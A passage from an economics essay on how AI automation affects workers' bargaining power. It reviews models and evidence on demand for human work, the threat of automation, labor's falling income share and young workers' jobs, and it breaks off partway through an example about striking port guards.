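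The wage formula from the first section, w = o + β(c − o), gives the same result. Under full automation, the compute that would replace a worker costs the same in any job, so every employer offers the worker the same wage. The worker's outside option, o, then equals the cost of a replacement, c, and a union has nothing to bargain over. In practice, a strike could still hurt the employer until compute was moved to the strikers' jobs, a delay the model leaves out.

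The models also assume that people keep what they own, an assumption that matters more as wages shrink. In the land economy, a worker who owns the land has an income of about 7.7, of which only 0.18 is wages. Thompson and colleagues warn that the shareholders of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then be paid less than their work adds. The same power could threaten the worker's ownership of the land. None of these models explains why the robots' owners would keep paying 7.5 in rent to someone whose work they could do without.

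## Will people keep paying for human work that a machine could do?

Restrepo's assumption that enough compute can replace anyone is weakest when human involvement is part of what people are buying, as with a live concert by human musicians. A robot orchestra might play every note as well as they do, but it can't provide a human performance.

If people keep wanting such goods, some human work will stay scarce no matter how capable machines become. Economists disagree about whether that work would make up most of the economy or a tiny part of it.

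### How a mild taste for human work can take over spending

Philip Trammell works through an example in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). People in it consume only machine-made goods, K, and human work, L, and their satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

The first term cannot exceed 10 and the second cannot exceed 1. These people could live very well without any human work, and they value even the first bit of it only a tenth as much as the first bit of machine-made goods.

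Prices depend on marginal utility, which is the extra satisfaction from one more unit. For machine-made goods it is 10e^(−K), which shrinks toward zero as K grows. For human work it is e^(−L), which stays constant if the amount of work does. In the table, L stays at 1 while machine output grows.

| Machine-made goods per person | Price of one unit of human work, in machine-made goods | Share of spending on human work |
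| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 12% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 810 | 99% |

When K doubles from 5 to 10, people own twice as many machine-made goods, but each unit is worth only about 1/150 as much. All the goods together are therefore worth far less than before, compared with an hour of someone's time.

The result depends on the ceiling of 10. If each doubling of machine-made goods halved their marginal utility, labor's share would stay constant, and if it cut their marginal utility by less than half, labor's share would fall.

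Human work is also a luxury in this example: people spend a larger share of their budget on it as they get richer. When there are five units of machine-made goods per person, someone with less than about 38% of the average budget buys no human work, and a very rich person spends about five-sixths of their budget on it.

Trammell thinks most growth models underrate this possibility because they treat everything the economy makes as a single output. In such a model, labor's share of income stays high only if people remain essential for making machines as well as for giving concerts. That is much harder to believe than a future in which machines build machines unaided but audiences still want human performers.

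### Do richer people buy more human service?

The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, is more hopeful than Trammell but makes a more modest claim. He expects spending and jobs to move into what he calls the relational sector, where the person providing a service is part of what the customer buys. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and the arts. He accepts that labor's share of income may fall, but expects it to remain substantial.

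His argument starts with structural change, the long-run movement of spending and jobs from one sector to another. Farms employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employ less than 2% today. Food became cheap, but people could eat only so much of it, so they spent the savings first on manufactured goods and then on services.

Spending could have shifted because relative prices changed, or because people want different things as they get richer (the income effect). Imas relies on a 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who estimate that income effects account for more than 75% of the shift. If the same holds for AI, cheap machine-made goods will leave people with more money, and they will spend it on what richer people already buy. In 2022, the top fifth of US households by income spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the bottom fifth. The gap was much wider for eating out,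 entertainment and education.

Spending data are good evidence that people want more services as they get richer, but weaker evidence that they want humans to provide them. Until recently, nobody could buy a lesson or a medical consultation without paying for a person's time. A parent who spends more on tutoring may value having a human tutor or may only want better exam results, and the data can't show which.

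Imas cites Starbucks as an example of customers choosing people over machines. According to Fortune (2026), the company cut staff and automated its stores for years, then began hiring more baristas. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, along with ceramic mugs and better seats. Only the notes need a human, so the case is weak evidence of how much customers value the barista.

In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas said "We don't have any data" that would settle which jobs are relational. He wants researchers to ask customers how much they would pay for a service done entirely by machines, and how much if a person did one particular task. A patient might be happy for AI to handle the insurance forms but pay extra to hear a diagnosis from a doctor. The doctor's job would then survive, but without most of its current tasks.

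### Experiments on the human premium

Imas has some experimental evidence from work with Graelin Mandel. They asked people to bid for art prints and varied what they said about AI's part in making the print. Exclusivity (one copy instead of many) raised the value of human-made art by 44% and of AI-generated art by 21%. Imas concludes that people see anything AI makes as easy to copy, however few copies exist.

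The essay doesn't give the number of participants. In the interview with Patel, Imas said that participants paid real money, that different groups saw the human-made and AI-made versions, and that the print was either the only copy or one of 500. He also said the number of copies made no difference to the price of AI art, which doesn't match the 21% gain in the essay. That gain may have been too small to be statistically significant, but he doesn't say so in either place.

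The 44% is how much more people pay to own the only copy of a human-made print, not how much more they pay for human art than for AI art.

The idea behind the experiment comes from Imas and Madarász's *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (2023). They argue that people want a thing more when others want it and can't have it. None of their four experiments involved AI.

| Participants | Item | What happened when the experimenters excluded other buyers |
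| --- | --- | --- |
| 118, in a lab | Custom T-shirt | The median offer was $5, against $2.50 with nobody excluded |
| 274, in a lab | Custom T-shirt, sold by auction | Four bidders left from a group of six bid nearly 60% more on average than six bidders with nobody excluded |
| 446, online | Art print | Offers rose by 68 cents when three others might miss out instead of one, if those others wanted the print at least as much |
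| 100, online | Art print | The median offer rose from $4 to $6 |

In the third experiment, offers didn't rise significantly when the excluded people wanted the print less than the bidder did. That supports the theory, since just believing that rare things are better would have raised offers in both cases. Offers in the last experiment rose by 50%, although Imas's essay describes the increase as nearly a doubling. Among the 53% of people who offered more when others were excluded, though, the median rose by almost 80%, from $5 to $9.

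These experiments show that exclusivity can raise prices, at least for T-shirts and prints. They are weaker evidence that human workers will receive the extra money, because a company can also ration things that machines make. Imas and Madarász calculate that the seller in their last experiment would earn more by turning away 40% of customers.

*Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many studies in which participants rated the same painting less beautiful and less valuable when researchers labeled it AI-made. In one study, participants did this even though they said they couldn't tell AI-made and human-made works apart.

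The evidence on payment is more mixed. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but they weren't asked to actually pay. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) gave 654 people a short story labeled as written by a human or by AI. Readers rated the AI-labeled story lower but were willing to pay just as much to finish it. In research at Columbia Business School, people valued art labeled as AI-made 62% less in one exercise, but when AI wasn't mentioned, they didn't place a higher value on the same human work.

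Artists may do worse in real markets than in these experiments. Goldberg and Lam studied an online image marketplace and concluded that AI images are substitutes for human-made ones, according to Stanford GSB. If buyers prefer human work only when a label reminds them of AI, that preference will protect artists only where sellers have to disclose the use of AI or artists can prove they didn't use it.

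### What it would take for labor demand to reach zero

The economist Brian Albrecht, who writes Economic Forces, traces each purchase back through its supply chain and adds up all the human work involved, which he calls embodied labor. A cup of coffee contains the work of a barista, a roaster, a trucker, a farmer and the people who built the truck. Demand for human labor reaches zero only if no purchase pays for human work at any stage of the supply chain.

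When AI makes one product cheaper, customers spend the savings on something else, which may contain more human work. Albrecht points out that this has happened before. US consumers spent mostly on physical goods in 1929 but now spend about two-thirds on services, which pay a larger share of their value to workers. Heavy use of software hasn't displaced workers either. Labor's share is 67% in the industries that buy the most software for their size and 55% in those that buy the least.

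He then considers an extreme case in which 85% of spending goes to things with no human labor in them, and the other 15% goes to things that are at least 30% human labor, such as elder care, surgery and live performance. Labor's share of income would then be at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%.

The floor could be lower than this, though Albrecht calls it the lowest possible bound. His arithmetic is right, but he chose both numbers for illustration, and nothing in the accounting prevents either from falling. The 15% also has to be a share of all spending, including what companies spend on new machines. If half of all spending went to machines that build more machines, and people spent 15% of the remainder on human-intensive services, the floor would drop to 2.25%.

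Even a labor share of 4.5% would be a drastic fall from the US share of 58.4% in 2019. The economy would have to grow about 13-fold for total pay to return to its 2019 level. That growth is conceivable with full automation, so even this low a minimum share could support decent wages.

Albrecht and Trammell disagree less than they seem to. Albrecht argues that labor's share won't reach zero. Trammell thinks it probably will in the long run, but adds that a share that settled below 5% would have much the same consequences for inequality and influence as a share of zero.

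### What could crowd out human work

Trammell gives several reasons to doubt his own example.

Beaches, minerals, historical artifacts and patented products will stay scarce, as human time will, and any of them could absorb the money that people save on machine-made goods. Mining accounts for 1.2% of US GDP. Arts, entertainment and recreation account for 1.1%, with wages in that sector making up less than 0.6%. Either sector's share would have to grow enormously to dominate the economy, and the utility example gives no reason to expect spending on musicians to reach that point before spending on minerals.

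People and governments buy some things to get ahead of a rival, including weapons, cybersecurity, lawyers and advertising. If two hostile countries both double their robot forces, neither is any safer, and each has about as much reason as before to keep up. So spending on the contest doesn't have to fall as robots get cheaper. If the larger force almost always wins, military spending could take an ever larger share of income. In a lawsuit, extra legal work may eventually stop affecting the verdict, and spending on lawyers would then shrink as a share of income.

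Some desires may have no limit. Trammell mentions longer life, and philanthropy by people who would pay to create happy artificial minds. Rich people who compete for status may also prefer owning the biggest company to employing the largest staff, in which case their money would go into more machines.

His most important objection is that new products can draw spending away from things people still like. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend nearly all their income on singers. People are far richer now but still spend almost nothing on singers, because inventors came up with other things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of US soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth now, because Americans got many more drinks to choose from,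 not because they stopped liking it. Advanced AI could invent new products much faster than people have.

The recent history of computing fits both sides. Manufacturers have multiplied the number of transistors in the world at least a trillionfold, yet the share of income spent on computing has fallen, much as one would expect from the utility example for machine-made goods. But Patel points out that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent in mid-2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips were available. As AI models improved, people found more valuable uses for the chip.

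Imas replies that today's rich can choose from an enormous range of machine-made goods but still pay for handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. Trammell answers in a comment under Imas's essay that the rich have bought more human-made things than the poor since the Dark Ages. Societies as a whole have since become hundreds of times richer without shifting toward human-made things, so what today's rich buy may be a poor guide to what everyone will buy later.

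Trammell is more convincing about the long run, at least for performers, though Imas can fairly object that performers are a small and unusual part of the sector he has in mind. Joachim Hubmer's research on US spending, which both cite, partly supports each view. Richer households spend a larger share on labor-intensive goods and services, but labor's share of national income has fallen as the country got richer, because new technology kept creating uses for capital.

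The last objection is about time. Trammell changes the formula to

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

where L is now the fraction of a person's time spent with a human provider and N is the quality of machine-made goods. Suppose N is 2 and K is 3. Someone who spends all their time on machine-made entertainment gets 1.90, while someone who gives half of it to human performers gets 1.45. They would be worse off going to the human show even if the ticket were free. Trammell thinks many people already feel this way about taxis, preferring a driverless Waymo to an Uber with a driver.

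This is a serious problem for concerts, restaurants and guided walks, which compete for customers' free time. It matters much less for childcare, which saves parents time. It also doesn't apply easily to a hospital patient who wants company, although better AI companions could compete there too.

### Jobs that exist because the law requires a person

Governments can require that a human do the work even when customers would accept a machine. Economic Forces predicts that legal reasons alone will keep people in surgery, aviation, structural engineering and some financial advice, at least for a while. Part of the delay is practical, since a hospital can't change who is liable for mistakes as quickly as a company can demonstrate a new chatbot.

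If the law requires a licensed worker to do a job, an employer cannot replace that worker with AI. The cost of replacing the worker is then the cost of hiring someone else with the same license, which can be high if few people have one.

But a rule requiring human approval may not require many humans. Suppose the law requires a doctor to approve every scan, and AI lets each doctor approve 400 a day instead of 50. Unless hospitals order more scans, they will need only an eighth as many doctors to approve them. If the other doctors all keep their licenses, there will be eight qualified people for every job. The rule would still guarantee work for some doctors, but it would do little to keep their pay up unless the profession also limited the number of licenses.

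Whoever made a rule requiring human work can repeal it. Legislatures pass licensing laws and often leave the details to professional boards, while courts help decide who is responsible when a machine makes a mistake. If machines start making fewer errors than the people checking them, hospitals and patients who want cheaper scans would have a good argument for dropping a rule that requires human checks for safety.

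Some license holders might even agree to loosen the rules that reserve work for humans. A doctor who owns a clinic could gain from employing fewer doctors, much as farmers who owned horses could gain from buying tractors. Rules should last longer if people outside the profession also support them. For example, voters may want a human judge to sentence them, no matter how accurate a machine is.

The bargaining power workers get from such rules depends on politics. The handloom weavers also asked for legal protection, and Parliament turned them down when they had few votes and employers had other ways to make cloth. A licensed profession is in a better position because the law already protects it, but it needs enough political influence to keep that protection.

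### Would these jobs give most people leverage?

Imas counts nearly 50 million US workers in relational fields, roughly three in ten of the country's workers. That is far more than the arts employ, though it presumably includes many people customers never meet, such as hospital billing clerks. The number of jobs is also weak evidence of how much the workers could demand.

Workers could have rather limited leverage even with a labor share of 99%. In Trammell's example, each person has ten units of machine-made goods and 99% of spending goes to human work. If every worker went on strike, customers would lose only about 6% of their total satisfaction. They would give up as much as 72% of their machine-made goods to end the strike, because those goods would be so plentiful that losing that many would lower their satisfaction by only the same 6%. Workers could therefore win a great many goods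 by striking, but they would find it much harder to win anything their customers valued highly, such as a share of political power.

A strike by everyone is also hard to organize, and most workers would bargain from a weaker position. A customer who wants a human barista seldom insists on a particular one. The café can replace a barista at whatever wage the next person would accept, and if AI has taken over most other jobs, plenty of people may accept very little. Handloom weavers suffered from this kind of competition for work before power looms did them much harm. The relational sector could create jobs for nearly everyone who wanted one and still pay most of them badly.

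Stars would do far better, because football fans want to watch Lionel Messi, not just any human. Trammell warns that a few top entertainers could sustain labor's share of income by themselves while everyone else's pay kept shrinking relative to the economy.

Carers are somewhere in between. A therapist who has treated someone for years is hard to replace, and so is a nanny whom a child trusts, so both have some power to ask for more. But their leverage is over patients and families, because a strike by carers wouldn't stop a power station or a chip factory that ran without people. Many carers would also be reluctant to use that leverage.

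Pay in the relational sector would also depend on who had money to spend. In Trammell's example the poorest people buy no human work, so if income from machines went to a small group, most carers and performers would compete for the same few rich customers. Imas limits his argument to rich countries. He worries more about poorer ones that make goods for export, where workers could lose their foreign buyers to machines before many people at home could afford personal service.

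## Are workers already losing bargaining power?

A machine can lower pay before any employer installs it, as in the $100 bargain in the first section. Workers may therefore already be losing bargaining power in jobs that AI hasn't taken, and employment figures wouldn't show it. Nobody records what an employer would have paid if the machine didn't exist, so economists have to infer any loss from other evidence.

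### How the option to automate lowers pay

Leduc and Liu argue in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (2024) that the threat of automation weakens workers in wage negotiations. An earlier draft, *Robots or Workers?* (2020), written at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, describes their model and estimates.

The model starts from a standard theory of job search. Employers with vacancies meet job seekers at random, and each pair bargains over the wage. If they can't agree, the worker stays unemployed and the employer still has the vacancy, so the employer's outside option is the value of an open vacancy.

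Leduc and Liu added robots to this. At the start of each period, an employer with an unfilled vacancy finds out what it would cost to install a robot. If the robot is cheap enough, the employer installs it and withdraws the vacancy. If not, the employer advertises for a worker. Leaving out the discount for waiting, the value of a vacancy is

V = −κ + qE + (1 − q)(aR + (1 − a)V′)

Here κ is the cost of advertising the job, q is the chance of filling it, and E is what a filled job is worth to the employer. If nobody takes the job, a robot will be cheap enough next period with probability a. R is what that robot would be worth, and V′ is what the vacancy would be worth next period without it.

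Suppose that if talks with a candidate break down, the employer has a one in ten chance of getting a robot worth $50,000 more than an open vacancy. That chance makes walking away worth about $5,000 more to the employer. If the two sides split the gain from a deal equally, the candidate's total pay over the life of the job falls by about $2,500, even though the employer would probably not have gotten the robot.

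In this model, the option to automate also makes vacancies more valuable, so employers create more of them. Workers may find jobs more easily as a result, though they may also find it harder to get a raise. Employment can in principle rise or fall.

### What the model explains in US data

Leduc and Liu wanted to explain why wages respond so little to a shortage of workers. They fitted the model to quarterly US data on unemployment, vacancies, real wage growth and productivity growth from 1985 to 2018. The number of vacancies per unemployed person varied about 40 times as much as real wages did. In the standard search model, wages respond much more, because employers bid up pay to compete for scarce workers.

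When Leduc and Liu removed automation from the model, the ratio dropped from 40 to about 9. In their account, robots are worth more in a boom, so the threat of automation grows just when workers could otherwise ask for more. This fits the later years of the recovery from the 2007–2009 recession, when US unemployment was very low but pay grew slowly. They also tested a simpler explanation, that workers had become weaker bargainers (a lower β in the wage formula). This also held wages down in booms, but much less.

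The match with 40 doesn't test the theory, because Leduc and Liu chose the model's settings to fit those same figures. The drop to 9 shows how much the robots matter inside the model, but long contracts and employers' reluctance to cut pay also keep wages steady. The model also treats all workers as identical and robots as perfect substitutes for them. The model is a good demonstration that a threat alone could have large effects, but it's weaker evidence that the threat has had those effects.

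### Testing the threat directly

A direct test needs workers who could be replaced by a machine their employer hasn't bought. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, looked for them in the Current Population Survey, a large survey of American households, using an index of how easy each occupation is to automate. According to Leduc and Liu, who cite a 2018 version, he used the survey's 2013 data and an index by Frey and Osborne. Among workers with similar observable characteristics, wages grew more slowly for those in occupations that were easier to automate.

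Arnoud concludes that the threat of automation lowers wages even where nobody adopts the technology, and that it makes experience in an occupation pay off less. His abstract doesn't give the size of these effects. Easily automated occupations also differ from others in ways a survey may miss. For example, they may be easier to move abroad. And if some employers had already automated, the people they laid off would have competed for the remaining jobs, which would have lowered pay even without the threat.

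Arnoud also finds that the threat lowers wages more where unions are stronger, as the wage formula predicts. In the earlier example, the $60 machine lowered the daily wage by $20 for a worker with a β of 0.5 and by $32 for one with a β of 0.8. The second worker lost more because their wage was higher to begin with, but they still earned more than the first.

In *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, Byambasuren (2025) measured employer power in German manufacturing from 1997 to 2018 using the markdown, which compares what one more worker adds to a plant's revenue with what that worker earns. Workers earned 79 cents per euro of this added revenue at the average plant and 89 cents at the median plant. These figures reflect employer power from all causes and don't isolate the effect of robots.

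To isolate the effect of robots, Byambasuren compared local areas whose industries gave them different levels of exposure to robots. German employers may buy robots because of conditions that also affect pay, so the study uses only the part of German exposure that robot use in other rich European countries predicts. It compares areas rather than individual plants because workers can feel threatened by a robot at a neighboring plant, even if their own plant has none.

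Robots increased employers' power over routine workers, but only in parts of East Germany where unions were weak and workers couldn't easily reach other jobs. In German manufacturing as a whole, employers' power fell even as robots spread. Routine workers also faced less employer power, on average, than workers in other kinds of jobs. So automation does seem to threaten workers' bargaining power, but in Germany other forces outweighed it for most workers. Byambasuren also cites less direct studies of information technology, with mixed results. One found that US plants that invested more in it had larger markdowns, meaning that wages were further below the value workers added. Another found that it made little difference to workers' bargaining power in France.

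Arnoud finds larger losses where unions are strong, and Byambasuren finds them where unions are weak. Both could be right, since they measure different things in different countries. The results may differ because of what unions bargain over, though neither study tests this. A union that bargains only over pay gives its members more to lose from automation, but one that can also influence how employers use machines may make the threat to automate less believable. German workers have some of this influence through works councils, elected bodies that share in decisions at a plant.

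The threat of a machine can even raise pay. Byambasuren describes a 2023 study in which Cavounidis and colleagues looked at what happened to American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, when motor trucks arrived. Young people avoided a trade that seemed to have no future, so employers had to pay more to anyone who still entered it. Handloom weavers didn't get this protection, because newcomers kept entering the trade after pay began to fall. If young people avoid jobs threatened by AI in the same way, starting pay could rise in an occupation that is about to disappear.

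### Firms automate the best-paid jobs first

In Leduc and Liu's model, pay falls and the worker keeps the job. But an employer often can't cut pay so easily, because a union contract may set it or the employer may pay extra to keep staff motivated. In those cases, the employer has a reason to use the machine instead of just threatening to.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) model this case in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*. In their model, a job pays a basic wage multiplied by a markup that represents worker rent. Firms automate a task when a machine costs less than the full wage, including the rent, without considering what the worker could produce elsewhere.

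Suppose people with a certain skill can earn $20 an hour in most jobs, but one factory pays them $27 under a union contract. A machine could do either kind of job for $24 an hour. The factory buys the machine and saves $3 an hour, but employers who pay $20 have no reason to. The replaced worker moves to a $20 job and loses $7 an hour. That $7 came from the union contract, not from scarce skill, so the worker's labor is worth only $20 elsewhere. Society loses $4 an hour because it uses $24 worth of equipment to free up that labor.

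Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for signs that automation eliminates jobs with high rents, meaning pay above what workers could earn elsewhere, in US data from 1980 to 2016. If it does, the largest pay losses within a group of similar workers should be near the top of the group's pay range. They found the largest losses between the 70th and 95th percentiles. They also estimated rents from how much pay differs between industries and occupations for similar people, how much people lose after being laid off, and how rarely they quit. By these measures, the groups most exposed to automation had shifted the most from high-rent to low-rent jobs.

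| Effect of automation in the US, 1980–2016 | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Share of the rise in wage inequality between groups | 52% |
| Part of that due to lower demand for a group's work | 42 percentage points |
| Part due to lost rents | 10 percentage points |
| Average rent in the jobs lost | About 35% |
| Productivity gain from lower costs | 3% |
| Share of that gain offset by the loss of high-rent jobs | 60–90% |
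| Productivity gain that remained | 0.3–1.3% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo's work is probably the best evidence that automation has already cost workers some of what they had gained by bargaining. The loss of rents is more credible than the exact figures, which depend on a model of how displaced workers compete for other jobs. In an older study, Bound and Johnson attributed 10% to 20% of changes in pay between groups from 1979 to 1988 to lost rents. That is close to Acemoglu and Restrepo's one-fifth, but Bound and Johnson counted losses from every cause, not just automation.

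Acemoglu and Restrepo treat the rent attached to each job as fixed, so they count the losses of workers who leave good jobs but not of those who accept lower pay to keep them. If employers also used the threat of automation to reduce pay, total losses were larger. Their theory is also a modern version of Allen's account of the weavers, whose high pay made the first power looms worth using. Workers who win a raise but have no say over automation may give their employer a reason to automate.

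### Why labor's share of US income has fallen

The official US measure of labor's share covers businesses outside farming. The figures up to early 2026 come from *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026), and the latest figure comes from *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

| Period | Labor share |
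| --- | --- |
| Fourth quarter of 1960 | 66.2% |
| Most quarters since 2010 | About 54–57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |

The last figure is the lowest since the series began in 1947. A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That share could end the year below half for the first time since at least 1929. The two measures count different things, so the three-percentage-point gap between them is not a one-quarter fall in labor's share.

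The labor share can fall for reasons that have little to do with bargaining, so Phillips oversimplifies when he calls it a barometer of whether labor or capital has the upper hand. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) reports that economists disagree about how much of the decline comes from automation, weaker bargaining power, and changes in how statistics record business income.

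In *Are Workers Losing to Robots?*, a short paper for the San Francisco Fed, Leduc and Liu (2019) concluded that automation had contributed substantially to the decline in labor's share of income, partly by making workers more productive and partly by weakening them in wage talks. They also cite research by Graetz and Michaels on 17 countries from 1993 to 2007, in which industrial robots raised wages but raised productivity much more, which would reduce labor's share.

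AI can explain only a small part of the long decline, since the labor share was already mostly between 54% and 57% in the decade before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks AI had little to do with the productivity gains behind the recent fall. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, caution about hiring, and investment (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). In the second quarter of 2026, output grew 1.7% while hours worked grew only 0.3%. Pay rose 2.6%, roughly matching inflation.

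**Market concentration.** A company with few competitors can charge more without paying its workers more. Its profits then take a larger share of income even if its workers are as hard to replace as before. Phillips quotes Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, who finds that the return on capital has been unusually high since the pandemic. That fits weak competition, since competitors would normally invest until the return came down. But automation could also explain it, because in Korinek and Suh's simulations the return on capital rises when machines take over tasks faster than investors can build more machines.

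Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, worries that AI could increase concentration. He said in November 2026 that competition among AI companies could make the technology cheap for everyone, including small businesses (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). If a few companies dominate instead, he expects more of the gains to go to their owners and labor's share of income to keep falling.

**Measurement.** A doctor who owns a clinic can take the same income as salary or as profit. If more owners choose profit, the recorded labor share falls even though nobody's work or total income has changed. This could lower that share quite a lot, but it doesn't explain why an employee's pay would grow slowly.

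**Policy and unions.** Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favors stronger unions, think the usual focus on technology is a distraction. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (March 2024), they argue that pay has grown slowly because government decisions gave employers more power. They blame the decline of unions and a federal minimum wage that has lost much of its value, among other changes. They think the best policy on AI is to improve workers' bargaining position generally.

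Byambasuren's results support part of this argument. The same technology increased employers' power only in places with weak unions, so institutions seem to affect how much a technology weakens workers' bargaining power. But the claim that technology had little to do with slow wage growth is hard to reconcile with Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates. The two explanations also overlap, because employers can more easily threaten to automate when a union has lost members, and unions tend to lose members when their workers are easy to replace.

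The remedy may also become less effective as machines get cheaper, because a cheap machine leaves less for workers to win, however strong their union. Higher pay could also lead firms to automate sooner. An exception is where one employer dominates an area and has to raise everyone's pay to attract one more person. That makes hiring expensive and, as Acemoglu and Restrepo note, encourages too much automation. A modest minimum wage could then raise pay without making machines more attractive, because the employer would already be paying everyone the higher wage. Bivens and Zipperer's argument is therefore strongest where employers have the most power.

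### AI investment can hurt workers before AI replaces them

Spending on AI could weaken demand for workers even if AI never did anyone's job. Money that goes into data centers can't also pay for houses, shops or tools that people use. If companies borrow heavily to build data centers, interest rates may rise, and businesses that employ more people per dollar may cut back. In the earlier model of horses and workers, investors similarly moved their money from tools for people to machines that needed no workers.

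Roytburg reports several facts that fit this account. US investment is booming, but hiring is weak and high interest rates are hurting housing. Workers abroad also make much of the AI equipment that American companies buy. Net imports of large computers reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023.

Data centers also create jobs in construction and manufacturing, and one manager in Chicago told the Federal Reserve that without them the industry would be in recession. Interest rates were also high for other reasons, including inflation driven by oil prices. If the main problem is the cost of building AI, demand for workers should recover when the building slows down, but workers whom AI can replace wouldn't regain bargaining power that way.

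### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The most detailed evidence on AI and jobs comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into fifths by how much of the work AI could do. The table shows how employment changed between November 2022 and June 2026.

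| Group | Change in employment |
| --- | --- |
| All workers | About +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | About +4% |
| Workers aged 35–40, all occupations | About +11% |
| Workers aged 22–25, all occupations | About −2% |
| Workers aged 22–25 in the two most exposed fifths | About −11% |
| Workers aged 22–25 in the three least exposed fifths | About +10% |

For every 100 jobs young workers held in exposed occupations in 2022, there are now 89. If these jobs had grown by 10% like the others, there would be 110, so the gap is 19%. By the same measure, it was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study reported gaps of 13% and 16%, but they used a different method, so those figures aren't comparable with these.

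The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them lost or left their jobs. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no such gap. Employment fell where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, and stayed flat or grew where they use AI to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they haven't shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already growing at somewhat different rates before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. In a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, they also found that interest rates poorly explained why entry-level hiring had fallen so much more than other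 hiring.

The 19% may overstate the loss even if AI caused all of it. Some young people who couldn't get jobs in software probably took jobs in less exposed occupations, which would widen the gap by raising employment in the group used for comparison. The main sample could understate losses, because it includes only firms that stayed in ADP's records throughout, and most of the job losses in the Japanese silk industry were at factories that closed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they allowed for firms entering and leaving, so this probably isn't a serious problem so far.

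Other studies find little effect on overall employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite 2025 work by Chandar, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, and by Gimbel and colleagues, which found no widespread decline in jobs exposed to AI. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' own data, total employment in the most exposed occupations grew. Barr said in November 2026 that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers, though he saw signs that AI was replacing younger ones in some sectors. These findings are consistent with the gap for young workers, who are too few to change the total much.

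### What the job figures reveal about bargaining power

Steady employment is weak evidence that workers have kept their bargaining power. In Leduc and Liu's model, the threat of automation holds down pay during booms, when jobs are plentiful, so a study that counts only jobs would miss the loss of bargaining power.

Evidence on pay is more useful, and so far it gives little support to the idea that employers are using AI to push wages down. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms have adjusted hiring rather than base pay. That fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's assumption of rigid wages better than Leduc and Liu's model, in which wages adjust. But base pay excludes bonuses and shares. The data also cover only young people who were hired. If employers have become choosier, those hires may be stronger candidates who would once have earned more.

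Young workers have probably lost some bargaining power even if their base pay hasn't fallen. A 24-year-old programmer with one job offer can't refuse it as easily as one with three. Having fewer openings leaves workers with worse alternatives, which may affect their pay only later, when they ask for a raise or think about leaving. Having fewer openings may also affect their hours, location or training, which payroll data don't record.

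Experienced workers may be in a stronger position for now. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down, which is most of what a new graduate knows, and complements knowledge that comes from practice. If firms stop training beginners, experienced workers will become scarcer and could ask for more. Their position would then resemble that of the nurses in the clinic economy, whose pay was highest just before robots could do their work.

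This pattern also differs from the one Acemoglu and Restrepo found for earlier machines. AI seems to affect beginners first, although they rarely earn the largest rents. This is probably because firms can automate only the work that the technology can do. If AI becomes able to do senior work too, employers will have more to gain from replacing the people who earn the largest rents.

Comparisons between occupations can detect a loss of bargaining power in exposed jobs relative to other jobs, but not a loss that affects all workers equally. This limitation matters more as AI improves. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can similarly miss losses at the firms without it, where workers know their employer could adopt it next year. Pay offers to new hires, and the raises people get when they threaten to leave, would be better evidence than job counts. The pay people lose after a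 layoff is harder to interpret, because it can shrink or grow when workers lose bargaining power. It shrinks if employers had already pushed down the old wage, and grows if the other available jobs have become worse.

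## Can unions and contracts preserve leverage as machines improve?

A strike works when it stops work that the employer can't quickly replace. Strikers lose pay, so they need the employer to give in before their money runs out. Many unions never have to strike, because an employer who expects a large loss will pay to avoid it. A union's leverage therefore depends as much on how soon machines could take over the work as on what the machines cost.

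### Why 20 people can have more leverage than 1,000

Suppose a port employs 1,000 office workers and 20 guards who check trucks at its gates, and pays each of them $300 a day. If the office workers strike, invoices pile up and the port loses $100,000 a day. If the guards strike, no cargo gets in or out and the port loses $1 million a day. In either case, the port needs ten days to find and train replacements.

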